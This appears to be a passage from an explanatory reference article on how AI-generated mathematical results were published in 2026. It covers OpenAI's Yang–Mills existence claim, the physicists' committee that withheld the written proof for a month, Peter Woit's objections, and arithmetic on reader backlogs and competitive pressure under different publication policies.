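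The Association for Human Mathematics was much harsher. In a statement that The Indian Express quoted two days after the release, it said mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice. The association's roughly 750 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so it was unlikely to welcome any release from OpenAI. But the association was right that OpenAI had followed some of the rules for publishing results while rejecting the request to stop producing them in this way.

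### The Yang–Mills claim

On 26 October OpenAI announced another set of results and tried three ways of releasing them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It simply published a proof about waves. It also published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and asked experts, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations. It gave the physics results to a separate group of five physicists and let the group decide when to release them.

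Those results concerned *Yang–Mills theory*, the equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had made it mathematically rigorous. A solution to the Clay institute's Millennium problem on the subject must prove that the theory exists, meaning that some mathematical object satisfies a precise set of conditions and is Yang–Mills theory. It must also prove that the theory has a *mass gap*, which rules out massless particles. Of the two, OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It also made claims about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the strong force, and about a "unified completion" of the Standard Model of particle physics.

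The written material ran to 1,147 pages. OpenAI had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form the committee to examine it. He recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

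OpenAI had already waited nearly seven weeks before announcing the proof. Its announcement, quoted by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit of Columbia University on his blog, dates the written proof to 9 September and the finished Lean version to 16 October. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit (2026) objected to the proof being withheld after the announcement. AGMAI soon called for the immediate release of the details.

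### The case for holding the proof back

The committee defended itself in a later statement. OpenAI had brought the physicists an important claim that they had neither expected nor asked for, and they thought they were responsible for checking it before distributing it. They compared this to how moderators screen papers before posting them on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics.

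There is a case for checking the proof before releasing it. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October manuscripts within a day of publishing them, and checking them first could have spared readers the trouble of reading them. Few people have the background to judge a rigorous construction of a quantum field theory. If the 1,147 pages contained a fatal error, it would be better for five people to lose a month than for 50. The committee could also have prepared an explanation to publish with the proof.

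Immediate publication does not always help either. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been openly posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory. Woit describes their claimed proof for four dimensions as tens of thousands of pages that nobody had checked, in a form useless to readers. He called for the release of OpenAI's material, but once it was public he advised people to ignore long, unreadable batches of AI output and wait for a short paper explaining any new idea.

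### The case against

The comparison with arXiv doesn't fit because, as one of Woit's readers pointed out, arXiv's moderators do not publicise a paper's title and conclusions while withholding its text. OpenAI had already announced the result, so the committee's silence did not stop a misleading claim from spreading and only prevented other people from challenging it.

The choice of reviewers also mattered more because nobody else could see the proof. Woit thought Jaffe was the only committee member with expertise in constructing such theories rigorously. If the proof had been public, any specialist could have made up for a gap in the committee's knowledge.

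On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that OpenAI had proved existence. It published about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem.

Woit disputed this the next day. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the Millennium problem, which rules out "weak-existence (compactness)" unless a solution also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the required axioms. A compactness argument shows that a series of ever finer approximations has at least one limit, but may reveal little about that limit. The limit could be a theory of particles that never interact, which would not be Yang–Mills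 theory. Woit thinks OpenAI proved only this weak kind of existence.

Woit may be reading the rule too strictly. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description, and both have judged the result more favourably than he does. Jaffe served on the committee that approved it, and Witten, also a member of AGMAI, called it a "very important milestone". But an objection based on the wording of the problem needs a detailed answer. Right or not, Woit could raise this one within a day of seeing the code, after more than two weeks in which nobody had examined the claim in public.

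Once the code was out, there was little point in withholding the written proof, because within hours other groups were using AI agents to turn the code into readable documents and publishing them. About a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee gave in to what it called "a good deal of controversy" and released all the material.

The release did not settle the matter. In assessing the pure Yang–Mills material, the committee mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Woit (2026), in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the committee's assessments of the other two claims as highly incomplete. He also argues that the "unified completion of the Standard Model" has nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it contains no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Woit is a severe critic who expected little from the material, but anyone can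 now check his point about the Higgs field.

The month of secrecy seems to have achieved little that open review could not have. The committee confirmed what the Lean code proved, but neither its members nor anyone else came to fully understand the proof. The treatment of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks like a better model, because experts could prepare explanations while everyone else read the original. If reviewers need to work in private first, the laboratory should keep quiet about the result until they finish. That would avoid publicising a claim nobody can check, though it would make the laboratory more secretive.

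### Where the backlog goes

This reference's own example shows why later publication does little to help people keep up. Suppose a laboratory produces 30 results a month and people can absorb 10. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If people work through the backlog in order at 10 a month, a result that arrives at the end of that year waits two years for attention.

The next table shows how different policies would change the position after the first year.

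| Policy | Published but not absorbed | Held in the laboratory | Total backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Publish each result six months late | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Publish 10 results a month | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Produce 10 results a month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triple the number people can absorb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the laboratory publishes 10 results a month, it still has 240 that outside readers have never seen, even though the policy looks successful to them because they are up to date with everything published. The six-month delay is worse than no delay, because readers have nothing to read for the first six months and absorb only 60 results by the end of the year instead of 120.

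A delay can help if the laboratory uses it to screen its results and write them up more clearly. If a third of the results are faulty or trivial and its reviewers remove them, only 20 a month reach the public and the backlog after a year is 120. Clearer writing would let readers absorb more results in the same time.

Slowing production to match what people can absorb stops a backlog from growing but doesn't shrink it. If the laboratory cut production to 10 a month after the first year, the backlog would stay at 240. If the laboratory stopped production completely, readers would catch up in 24 months. If it kept producing 30 a month, readers would have to absorb 50 a month to catch up within a year.

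Mathematicians have begun to discuss how to increase their capacity, and thirty-two of them met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends shared repositories, reusable libraries of formal proofs, and more funding for students and early-career researchers. It also recommends that universities reward a wider range of work. The last change could matter a great deal for AI-written proofs, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining someone else's theorem currently has less to show a hiring committee than one who proves a new theorem.

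The participants acknowledge that many of these changes may temporarily increase faculty workloads. Experts who are training students or building libraries have less time to read papers, so the backlog could grow faster at first. A laboratory, by contrast, could immediately start giving its models fewer problems.

### What delay costs

Delayed publication gives some people knowledge that others lack. AGMAI warns of a two-tier system in which laboratories with private models get ahead of everyone else, and Capucci (2026), a mathematician summarising its advice, says companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to those models. Yang–Mills theory offers a small example. A research institute in Santa Barbara held a programme on AI and particle physics in the week or so before OpenAI's announcement, and Woit suspects that some participants knew what was coming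 but could not discuss it publicly. A laboratory can also let its models build on results that nobody outside has seen, so the gap may widen during a delay.

Secrecy also wastes work. For the 15 days after OpenAI said it had solved more than 100 unnamed problems, anyone working on a well-known open problem had reason to wonder whether to continue. A doctoral student could have spent those two weeks on a question that a model had already answered, or two years if the delay had been longer. The student might still learn a lot, but most people would want to know that a question had been answered before choosing to work on it.

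Competition makes any delay hard to maintain, because a company that thinks a rival is close has a strong reason to publish first. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI says it started using its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI says it will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, but it still benefits from the publicity.

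Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each month of independently publishing the same result. If a company withholds the result for six months, there is a 53% chance that the rival won't publish it first. With three such rivals, the chance falls to 15%. A company that slows production on its own has a similar problem, because its competitors can solve the problems it leaves alone. An agreement between the laboratories would make either kind of restraint last longer, but AGMAI can only advise them to reach one.
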